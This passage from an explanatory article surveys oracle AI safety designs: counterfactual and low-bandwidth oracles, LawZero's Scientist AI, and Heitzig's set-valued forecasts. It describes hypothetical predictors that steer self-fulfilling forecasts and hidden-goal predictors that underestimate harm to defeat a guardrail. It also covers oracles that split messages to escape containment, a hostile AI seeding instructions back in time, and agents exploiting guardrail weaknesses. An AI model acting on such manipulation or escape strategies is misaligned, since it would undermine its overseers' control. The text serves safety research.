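After an erasure, the owners still want the answer, but Armstrong and O'Rourke warn them not to put the same question to another oracle. If they do, the original oracle can predict that people will read the replacement's answer, and it will forecast their reaction.

In the shops example, suppose the newspaper asks a second oracle after an erasure, but gives up if it loses that answer too. The second oracle reports 20%. Publishing this raises the chance of bankruptcy to 24%, so the first oracle, which is scored on that outcome, reports about 24%. If the newspaper instead keeps asking until it has something to publish, every oracle faces the same situation and gives the same forecast p. After an erasure, there is a 99% chance that the newspaper publishes the next answer and a 1% chance that it has to ask yet again:

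p = 0.99(0.1 + 0.7p) + 0.01p

The solution is 1/3, the self-fulfilling forecast that the design was supposed to avoid. The erasures have only delayed publication.

Accepting the loss of 1% of answers is harder than it sounds. Hudson and Treutlein point out that people may rephrase a question or split it into parts without noticing that they are repeating it. Answers to related questions can also reveal the hidden answer. For example, a newspaper that loses its forecast for the shops might publish one for their main supplier, and readers could infer the missing forecast from it.

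Other people's oracles cause the same problem. Hudson and Treutlein imagine OpenAI and DeepMind each asking a counterfactual oracle about the price of semiconductors. Each oracle assumes that nobody will read its own answer, but takes into account that people will read the other's. Suppose two newspapers use such oracles to make forecasts about the shops, and when one forecast is missing, suppliers react to the other. If one oracle starts at 20%, the other says 24%, the first then moves to about 27%, and so on until both are close to 33%.

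If there are several self-fulfilling forecasts, the pair may settle on a harmful one, even though neither oracle is steering. The result could be worse if the oracles also treat their own choices as evidence about each other's, like the identical copies in two offices, because each might use the other's published answers to make its own hidden questions easier.

A commenter under Dai's post pointed out that all the oracles need to use the same random draw. If two newspapers each hide 1% of their answers independently, both answers will be hidden for only one question in 10,000. With a shared draw, both are hidden for one in 100, and each oracle learns about a world in which nobody reads either answer. This would require rival companies to cooperate, and predictions from human forecasters and the markets would still be public.

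### An oracle that counts later questions

The proof also assumes that the oracle is myopic, meaning that it considers only its penalty on the current question. In the shops example, announcing 20% instead of 0% lowers that expected penalty by only 0.0004. If a published answer could make 100 similar later questions perfectly predictable, it would lower the total expected penalty on them by 0.16, which is 400 times as much. An oracle that counted those questions would give a less accurate answer now to influence its readers.

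Shutting the oracle down after each answer does not remove this motive, since it might care about how well its successors score. Both its objective and its training procedure have to exclude later episodes. A commenter on Dai's post described a training procedure that breaks this condition even though it uses only the result of the current episode. The procedure scrambles all of a program's settings if the program fails and leaves them alone if it succeeds. Over a long period, only programs that succeed in every episode survive, including any that make later episodes easier for themselves.

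Christiano replied that such a procedure optimises performance over the whole period. He said most commonly used algorithms are known to optimise performance within each episode, at least roughly. Evan Hubinger thought a program might still end up optimising for later episodes if such programs are simpler or easier for training to find.

### Answers about an unadvised world

Even if everything works, the oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer. Heitzig objects that this premise is false as soon as anyone reads the forecast. In the shops example, the resulting error is four percentage points, but it grows as people come to rely on the oracle. If a hospital plans its shifts using the oracle's forecasts, the oracle will predict how long patients would wait on a day when the hospital had no forecast. roystgnr expected that governments and businesses would eventually depend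 on Predictors so heavily that every forecast would be of the economy crashing without them.

This kind of answer suits questions about future dangers because, as Holtman notes, people who ask them want a warning that will prove false once they act on it. Town planners who ask where the river will flood want to know where it would flood if nobody acted, so that they can build defences there.

Changing the imagined world could make other answers more useful. Hudson and Treutlein suggest replacing the hidden answer with one from a very simple oracle that always gives the same probabilities. If the simple oracle always gives the shops a 30% chance of bankruptcy, the real oracle predicts how people would react to that number and reports 31%. Publishing the 31% forecast leads to a 31.7% chance of bankruptcy, so the error falls from 4 percentage points to 0.7. But whoever chooses the simple oracle's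 number also influences the forecast.

Hudson and Treutlein also consider asking about a world in which nobody can build oracles. This would prevent the interactions between oracles, but no random draw can produce such a world, so there would be nothing to train on. Such a world might still contain useful AI safety research, but it would be too different from ours to contain, for example, sensible policies for delaying the development of advanced AI.

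### A short list of permitted answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, lets people read every answer but restricts what the oracle can say. The owners write a list of answers that they are confident cannot lead to the oracle's release. For example, the list might name the companies on a stock exchange. The oracle would get a reward of 1 for choosing the company whose shares do best over the next week, 0 for choosing the worst, and something in between for the others.

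This oracle can still influence the outcome, because investors may buy whatever it names. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions that are "top answer preserving", meaning that the best answer is the same whether or not the oracle gives one. The worst questions let the oracle make an unlikely outcome likely just by naming it. Restricting the oracle to a list of answers limits what it can achieve by steering, but does not remove its incentive to steer.

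With this design, people can judge the results afterwards, so they don't have to define success in advance. They could ask the oracle which of several research projects to fund, fund its choice and another project picked at random, and reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out. This works if the oracle can predict what they will think of a project.

Combining short answers can make them dangerous. Suppose the owners believe that any message of up to 5 bits is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so the answer takes 10 bits. If they ask two oracles for half the answer each and can check only the whole, the oracles could each supply half of a message that leads to their release. To prevent this, the owners need to be able to check and reward one half before they ask for the other.

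### The contest for useful questions

Both designs rule out follow-up questions and long conversations. In his 2019 post *Contest*, Armstrong offered $1,000 for safe and useful questions to put to either oracle. He announced the winners in *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* in June 2020.

Dai won the $350 prize for the counterfactual oracle. One of his entries asked the oracle to predict the best posts that would appear on the AI Alignment Forum, a site for research discussions, in a future period. After an erasure, the researchers would write their posts as usual, and a program would measure how closely the prediction matched the most popular ones. If there was no erasure, the researchers could read the predicted posts immediately. Armstrong wrote that the best suggestions all used the oracle to automate or speed up difficult human work.

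The plan can be no safer than the posts the oracle predicts. One reader asked what would happen if another AI wrote some of those posts to manipulate people. Dai suggested using a private forum for a trusted team instead. He also noted that the oracle might produce text that exploits weaknesses in the program that measures similarity, which might require a simpler measure.

Dai and a contributor called William_S shared the $350 prize for the low-bandwidth oracle, Dai for proposing that it predict crime and William_S for proposing that it criticise plans. Hubinger received $50 for proposing that, after an erasure, a person answers the question with the oracle's help on smaller questions. The oracle would learn to predict the assisted person's answer, and its predictions could then help people with still harder questions. Christiano received another $50 for criticising the idea.

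A contributor called cousin_it won $150, the largest of the smaller awards, for finding a flaw. cousin_it had proposed that, if the oracle stays silent, its owner should spend a week watching events and then write the most useful message possible to their past self. The oracle would try to predict that message. But during that week, the owner might consult another oracle and pass on its answer, and that oracle might be predicting a message from a week later still. If a hostile AI eventually appeared in the silent world, it could insert instructions into this chain and help bring about its own creation much earlier.

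Dai pointed out that such an AI would have to give something up in its own world to gain power in a world where the erasure never happened, and it might not choose to. Another reply led to a rule that whenever an oracle that looks N days ahead has an erasure, the owners stop using all oracles for N days. Because erasures are rare, insurance could compensate the owners' clients. cousin_it accepted that this rule breaks the chain. A hostile AI that appears within those N days could still send a message back one step, because the oracle's task is to predict whatever its owner would have received.

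## The Scientist AI predictor, trained without feedback from consequences

A counterfactual oracle learns from its own answers only when nobody has read them. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, and his colleagues at LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, want to build a predictor that never learns from the effects of its answers. They call the system Scientist AI. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, they argue that its central part, which estimates how likely statements are to be true, would be very unlikely to acquire a hidden goal.

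LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates the danger that a predictor will make its own predictions come true with the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil at the World Cup and has to predict the result. He can make sure he is right by predicting a defeat and then playing badly. The designers accept that their predictor will influence events, but they want nothing in its training to reward it for that influence.

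Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, describe an agent as something with intelligence, a range of possible actions, and a preference for some outcomes over others. They want to keep the intelligence, restrict the actions and remove the preference. They compare the predictor to a simulation of the laws of physics, which predicts an apple's fall in the same way no matter who is under the tree.

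### Separating what is true from what somebody said

Language models learn from text that people wrote to persuade, entertain or deceive, so a model that imitates the text may also imitate the writers' aims. It may also repeat a false claim because many people have made it. Scientist AI's designers want to prevent both problems by rewriting the training data, a process they call contextualisation.

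The new data would present direct measurements, the results of computations and proven theorems as facts. Everything else would appear as a "communication act", which records who said something, where and when. For example, the data would record that the Flat Earth Society claimed in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards. That record is true even though the claim is false. If somebody flooded the internet with similar claims, the predictor would mainly learn more about the people who make them.

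To learn about the world from such records, the predictor has to explain them. Whenever somebody claims x, the predictor's training has to include the truth of x as one possible reason for the claim.

Suppose a company says that its new drug works. About 20% of such drugs work, and companies make this claim for 95% of the drugs that work and 60% of those that don't. The claim raises the probability that the drug works only from 20% to 28%. An independent laboratory would say the same of 70% of working drugs and 10% of the others, so if it also says that this drug works, the probability rises to 73%. A language model asked to continue the company's press release might simply write that the drug works.

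Scientist AI is supposed to do this kind of calculation for any statement people can express in words, mathematics or code. The designers begin with a prior, which assigns probabilities to causal explanations of the world before the predictor has seen any data. It gives shorter explanations higher probabilities, much as Solomonoff induction does for shorter programs. Updating the prior on the whole dataset gives the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that the predictor should report.

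Nobody can calculate this posterior exactly, so a neural network approximates it. The network's training error is zero only if it gives the posterior probability for every question. Bengio and his colleagues call such a predictor honest because no aim influences its answers, but it can still be wrong if the data are poor.

Another component, the Explainer, suggests statements that might help with a question, such as the steps of a proof. The predictor estimates how likely each one is and combines these estimates. Fornasiere and colleagues think even misleading or self-serving suggestions would be acceptable, provided that the predictor judges them neutrally.

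### Training that ignores consequences

The central requirement is consequence-invariant training, which means that nothing in training may reward, rank or select a predictor because of what its answers cause in the world. Engineers therefore can't release several versions and keep the one whose forecasts come true most often. They have to choose between versions using the fixed training data.

The ban covers imagined consequences as well as real ones. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk about the project, Bengio (2025) warned against training a system to reduce the errors it expects to make after release. Such a system could benefit from biased predictions that persuade engineers to give it more computing power.

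The predictor still has to account for its own influence. In the example of the chain of shops, engineers would train it to answer questions such as "What would the chance of bankruptcy be if the newspaper published 10%?" The answer is 17%, and it would be 52% if the newspaper published 60%. Training compares each reply with the posterior probability for that question. It doesn't reward the predictor for making bankruptcy more or less predictable, because the predictor doesn't choose which number the newspaper publishes.

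A separate program, the scaffold, makes that choice. It looks for a self-fulfilling forecast, which for the shops is 33.3%. For the bank where both 5% and 95% would come true, it has to pick one using a rule that people wrote and can inspect. Bengio and colleagues suggest that the rule could be to pick the forecast with the lower predicted risk of harm. If no forecast would come true, the scaffold can publish the one that comes closest.

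A scaffold that picks 5% because a bank run would be harmful is steering the outcome. Unlike with the implicit goal described in 2012, somebody wrote this preference into the program, where others can read it and object to it.

Bengio and colleagues also define consequence-invariance mathematically. A predictor can be altered by relabelling future events that the prior treats as equivalent, such as by swapping heads and tails in every future coin toss. Training is consequence-invariant if it treats the original predictor and the relabelled one alike.

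One of their examples is a counter that starts at zero and moves one step left or right at a time. If the system announces any probability from 25% to 75% that the counter will move right, that becomes the true probability. A predictor with the goal of keeping the counter near 5 would announce 75% when the counter was below 5 and 25% when it was above. But the setup is symmetric around zero, so a consequence-invariant predictor must announce 50% at zero, and if it announces 75% at 3, it must announce 25% at −3. It therefore can't steer the counter towards 5 from every position.

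The mirror symmetry doesn't rule out every kind of steering. As Bengio and his colleagues point out, a predictor could still steer the counter towards zero, because zero is its own mirror image. It could also output 75% everywhere to the right of zero and 25% everywhere to the left, which would make most moves easier to predict. Ruling out a preference for predictable worlds would require other symmetries, and nobody has worked out how many of them a realistic prior would have.

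### The guardrail and the safety argument

The system would also check its answers before releasing them, using a check called the guardrail. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a procedure would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin, and the predictor puts the chance at 55%. The scaffold then uses the predictor to estimate how likely a listed harm would be if the user saw this number and if the user got no answer. If showing the number would raise the risk too much, the scaffold withholds it.

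The guardrail compares the odds of harm with and without an answer. If the chance were 1% without an answer and 30% with one, releasing the answer would multiply the odds of harm by about 42.

Because the guardrail relies on the predictor's own estimates, a predictor that underestimates harm can defeat it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* calls a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail raises the odds of a chosen harm above a limit that the designers set. The argument that training is unlikely to produce one has four steps:

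1. The harms in question, such as an escape from human control, require many unsafe answers. A dangerous predictor therefore has to underestimate the risk many times, in ways that fit together.
2. Training starts from a network with random settings, and very few random networks would make this pattern of errors. Among random networks with about the same training error, the dangerous ones are always a tiny share.
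3. Training rewards accuracy and receives no signal about consequences, so it doesn't search for dangerous networks. It can make them more common at a given level of error only by accident, and only by a limited factor.
4. The chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most the largest share in step 2 multiplied by the factor in step 3.

For example, if at every level of error at most one in a billion random networks is dangerous, and training makes dangerous networks at most 1,000 times more common, the chance that the trained network is dangerous is at most one in a million. The bound applies throughout training, so it also covers a network that engineers release before it has finished learning.

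Bengio used the game of Go to explain why such networks are rare. If only one move in 100 is good and a player needs 100 good moves in a row, random play succeeds with probability 10⁻²⁰⁰. A similar calculation applies to a predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot's messages. Suppose that serious harm requires the predictor to approve 100 dangerous messages to each of 100 users, and that 1% of networks would make any particular mistake. If the mistakes were independent, the share of networks that made all 10,000 would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

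### How secure the premises are

Step 4 follows by simple arithmetic once the share and the factor have limits. Nobody has measured either number, and Bengio and colleagues say neither can be computed directly in practice. The safety case therefore depends on their reasons for expecting both to be small.

The 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ figure is only an illustration, since the theorem doesn't assume that mistakes are independent. In a neural network they often wouldn't be, because one misconception can affect thousands of answers. Suppose the chatbot's checker has not learned that messages can change how people feel. It would estimate the same risk whether or not a message was sent, and so no added risk from any of the 10,000 messages. If one network in a million had this gap, the share of dangerous networks would be about 10⁻⁶.

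The designers require training to include enough questions about harm to correct such a general error. But their bound uses the largest share of networks that are dangerous at any level of error, including levels where networks have learned little. In their appendix, they also accept that dangerous networks could be far more common than estimated if harmful mistakes lie in directions that barely affect the training error.

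Step 3 is hard to check for a different reason. Random settings almost never produce an accurate network, so nobody can collect accurate random networks and count the dangerous ones. Engineers find accurate networks by training, which may favour some designs over others. For example, if networks that contain a general planner are easier to train to a given accuracy, planners will be more common among trained networks than among equally accurate random ones.

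Bengio and colleagues reply that a planner inside the predictor would still have to cause harm through its answers. It would either reveal its plans in the Explainer's statements or make many coordinated errors, which training penalises. This reply is stronger if causing harm would take large, frequent errors than if a few small ones would be enough.

Experiments could at least refute the rarity claim. Engineers could train many networks, group those with similar errors, and search each group for dangerous predictors. Finding many would show that the share is not tiny, but finding none would not prove the claim, because the search might have missed them.

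Readers who reject step 3 may still accept a simpler argument. If enough training brings the network arbitrarily close to the posterior, and if using the posterior behind the guardrail is safe, the finished system will be safe too. But the guardrail checks answers one at a time. If each of 1,000 answers multiplied the odds of harm by 1.01, every one might pass, yet together they would multiply the odds by about 21,000. Bengio and his colleagues therefore treat the safety of a whole series of answers as a separate assumption that designers must check.

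### What LawZero has still to build

Contextualisation is so far only a list of requirements, with no finished algorithm. The hardest part may be getting the predictor to interpret "x is true" as intended. Outside mathematics and measurement, almost all the data would be communication acts, so the predictor would rarely see an example of a plain fact. It might learn to read "x is true" as "reliable people say x", and then tell its users what an expert would say instead of what the evidence supports.

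The designers expect the predictor to learn the ordinary meaning of statements because one fact can explain many records. If a drug works, that explains the trial results, the doctors' reports and the translations of both, whereas a distorted meaning would fit only some of them. When asked which part of the programme might prove hardest, Bengio named the risk that these meanings drift, and said he couldn't completely rule it out. He suggested tests that compare how the predictor and a normal language model understand statements.

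A related problem is eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a system to report what it has worked out internally. Bengio expects that his predictor will sometimes answer "unknown" when it could have worked out the truth, but that with enough data and training it won't confidently state a falsehood. Its owners could then treat uncertainty about harm as a reason not to act. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* acknowledges that a network might still have knowledge it can't put into words.

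Feedback could also return through retraining after release. Suppose a newspaper publishes Scientist AI's forecasts, and a year later Scientist AI's engineers train a new version on data that includes bankruptcies those forecasts helped cause. The designers allow this, provided that the bankruptcies enter the data as ordinary records and nobody rewards the new version for them. The predictor can then learn how suppliers react to forecasts without learning to favour a particular reaction.

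Selection is more dangerous because keeping the best performers can reward influence even when each learner's own training does not, as experiments by Krueger and colleagues showed. LawZero's rule forbids its engineers from selecting versions this way, but it can't stop customers from doing so when they abandon less accurate predictors. Bengio and colleagues also admit it is hard to tell from a predictor's answers whether its training met the requirement.

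LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the paper, describes the argument as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. The argument covers only hidden goals that arise inside the predictor, not honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, a dataset designed to cause harm, or several predictors that influence each other, as the semiconductor forecasters did. The designers also measure safety by the probability of harm under the posterior, so the bound doesn't protect against dangers that the data don't reveal.

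The announcement claims there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. That may be true of the predictor's training, but the guardrail makes the system safer by withholding answers, some of them useful. The design also assumes that withholding an answer is the cautious choice, which is wrong when a hospital needs a forecast to prepare for an epidemic.

### Whether an oracle and its user together make an agent

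A predictor with no goals can still become part of a system that has them. Some critics of oracles think this removes the advantage of building one. They argue that if people ignore an oracle's answers, it is useless, and if people act on them, the oracle and its users together are as much an agent as any other system.

The best reply is that an agent would adjust its answers to the listener to get the result it wants, while a truthful oracle would not. Suppose a driver asks whether a bridge will hold a lorry, and the true probability is 90%. An agent that wants the lorry to cross would say "safe" to a driver who follows its advice and "unsafe" to one who always does the opposite, so that both cross. A truthful oracle would say 90% to both, even though only one of them would then cross.

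When a forecast changes the event it predicts, which forecast is correct can depend on how people react to it. For that reason alone, even a truthful oracle would give a bank's nervous depositors a different forecast than it would give calm ones.

The critics have a stronger case when people use an oracle's answers mechanically. Suppose somebody asks an oracle what code to put into a robot and installs whatever it prints. If the oracle searched many programs for one that achieves a task, the search has shaped the robot's behaviour toward that task, and the user's consent adds little protection. The same would be true of a scaffold that generates a million programs, asks Scientist AI how likely each is to work, and runs the one rated most likely.

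Bengio and colleagues accept that when a scaffold calls both the predictor and an untrusted agent, the whole system may be an agent even though the predictor is not. They aim to keep the goal in code that people can inspect, and to use a neutral predictor to judge the agent's proposed actions.

This arrangement is safer than an agent whose goal is hidden in its network, but it requires a very accurate predictor. If only one harmful program in 10,000 fools the guardrail, an agent that tests a million harmful programs will find about 100 that pass. In the discussion after his talk, Bengio said that designers would have to make sure their agents don't exploit the guardrail's weaknesses in this way.

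Users could also make the predictor imitate a person. Because its data include what people have said, it can estimate what a particular writer would say next, and a program could use those estimates to write whole texts. Fornasiere and colleagues propose that a public version should accept only questions about facts and refuse questions about what an agent would do, such as how an expert chemist would make an illegal drug. This rule would also block many harmless questions about how voters or customers will behave.

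### Why Heitzig reports a set of forecasts

In Scientist AI, the scaffold chooses between self-fulfilling forecasts. Heitzig, of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, wants to avoid this choice. He accepts that forecasts influence people, since people consult an oracle to act on its answers, but he worries about the discretion involved in picking one of several forecasts that would each prove correct.

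He also objects that the counterfactual oracle's questions have a false premise, because anyone who asks a question intends to read the reply. This objection is weaker against the questions that Fornasiere and colleagues recommend, which ask what would happen if the oracle gave each of several possible answers. Those questions correctly account for the reader's reaction to the answer, but they can still reveal several forecasts that would come true if the oracle gave them.

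In Heitzig's example of the founder whose investors read the oracle's answer, forecasts of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 would each come true. The forecast of 0.8 is unstable, because a slightly lower number would start a decline towards 0.1 and a slightly higher one a rise towards 0.9.

Instead of picking one of these numbers, the oracle would report a set of probabilities. If the only requirement is that the set contains the real probability, the oracle would still have to choose, because the set containing only 0.1 and the set containing only 0.9 both meet this requirement. The set of all probabilities from 0 to 1 always meets it too, but gives the founder no information.

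Heitzig therefore imposes a stricter condition. A reader may narrow the set down, for instance by paying attention only to its gloomiest numbers, and then act as if the oracle had reported only those. The set must contain the probability that results from every such reading, and it must contain nothing else. If f(C) is the probability of success after people act on a set C, the condition is:

C = { f(C′) : C′ is part of C }

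The oracle reports the smallest set that satisfies this equation. It can find the set by starting with no answer at all:

1. Estimate the probability if the oracle gives no information, and put this baseline in the set.
2. Work out how people would react to every part of the present set, and add the resulting probabilities.
3. Repeat the second step until it adds nothing new. If the additions never stop but keep getting closer to some value, include that value too.

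A theorem by Bronisław Knaster and Alfred Tarski guarantees that a smallest set exists. It requires only that enlarging the set never removes a possible reaction, which is true here because the larger set contains every part of the smaller one. Unlike the 1954 proofs that public forecasts can be correct, it doesn't require people's reactions to vary continuously with the forecast.

Unlike the rule of announcing the lowest correct number, Heitzig's rule doesn't depend on the question's wording, because it compares sets only by whether one contains another. If the answer to "Will the company succeed?" is 10% to 40%, the answer to "Will it fail?" is 60% to 90%.

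### From the baseline to the equilibrium

The result is especially simple if the oracle has to report an interval and people's reactions meet three conditions. A higher forecast must never make the event less likely, the reaction must have no sudden jumps, and people who read an interval must react no more extremely than they would to some single number inside it. Heitzig proves that the reported interval then runs from the no-information baseline to the self-fulfilling forecast that people would reach if they started from the baseline and kept updating.

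The chain of shops meets the conditions if its suppliers treat an interval like some number within it. Without a forecast, the chance of bankruptcy is 20%. Publishing 20% raises it to 24%, publishing 24% raises it to 26.8%, and continuing to publish each new figure brings the chance closer to 33.3%. The oracle would therefore report "20% to 33.3%". The lower end is the counterfactual oracle's answer, and the upper end is the only self-fulfilling forecast. If the suppliers react to the middle of the interval, the chance becomes 28.7%, which is still within the interval.

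Self-defeating warnings break the first condition. Suppose the student has a 60% chance of failing if her teacher says nothing, and a chance of 0.6 − 0.5p after a forecast of p. A forecast of 60% would frighten her into studying and lower the chance to 30%, while a forecast of 30% would raise it to 45%. If she treats an interval like a number inside it, the smallest consistent interval is 30% to 60%. The self-fulfilling forecast of 40% now lies inside the interval instead of at one end.

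In an extreme case, an event happens if the oracle stays silent or announces a probability below 50%, and doesn't happen otherwise. No single forecast is correct, so Heitzig's method gives an interval of 0% to 100%, which is true but useless. He shows that it does this only when no narrower set would be consistent.

### What the rule leaves to its designers

Heitzig also works through the example using a formula in which ambiguity unsettles the founder and pulls the outcome towards a baseline of 40%. This breaks the condition that people react to an interval no more extremely than to a number within it, so the simple result doesn't apply. The smallest set fills the range from 10% to about 26%, with a few scattered points up to 40%. It leaves out 80% and 90% because someone who starts from 40% moves down to 10% and never discovers the optimistic forecasts.

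A different rule treats the self-fulfilling forecasts equally by reporting the smallest consistent set that contains all of them and the baseline. In this example, that set is 10% to 90%. Both rules leave the oracle nothing to decide, and Heitzig doesn't say which is better.

According to his formula, the founder's company has about a 22% chance of success if she reads the smaller set and about 41% if she reads the wider one. Neither rule compares these outcomes, so the oracle isn't steering toward either one, but whoever selects the rule nearly doubles or halves the company's chances. The designers could select a rule because they like its effects, but people could at least see and debate that decision before anyone asks a question, which they couldn't do with a preference hidden inside a network.

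Heitzig suggests his rule as a way for Scientist AI's scaffold to choose without judging outcomes. Fornasiere and colleagues similarly suggested that the system could pick the consistent prediction that "commits the least about the future". But the scaffold publishes a single number, so it would need changes to publish a set. A set could also help the guardrail. If the estimated risk of harm ran from 1% to 20% and the limit was 5%, the scaffold could refer the decision to a person instead of relying on one uncertain number.

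The method's main practical weakness is that it requires estimates of how people would react to many answers they never see. Even if the oracle reports only intervals with whole-percentage endpoints, there are 5,151 possible intervals, and events test only the estimate for the one it publishes. If it misjudges how investors would react to the others, it may report the wrong interval. A predictor with a hidden goal could also distort those estimates to change which interval the rule selects, so Heitzig's proposal still depends on a predictor without such a goal.
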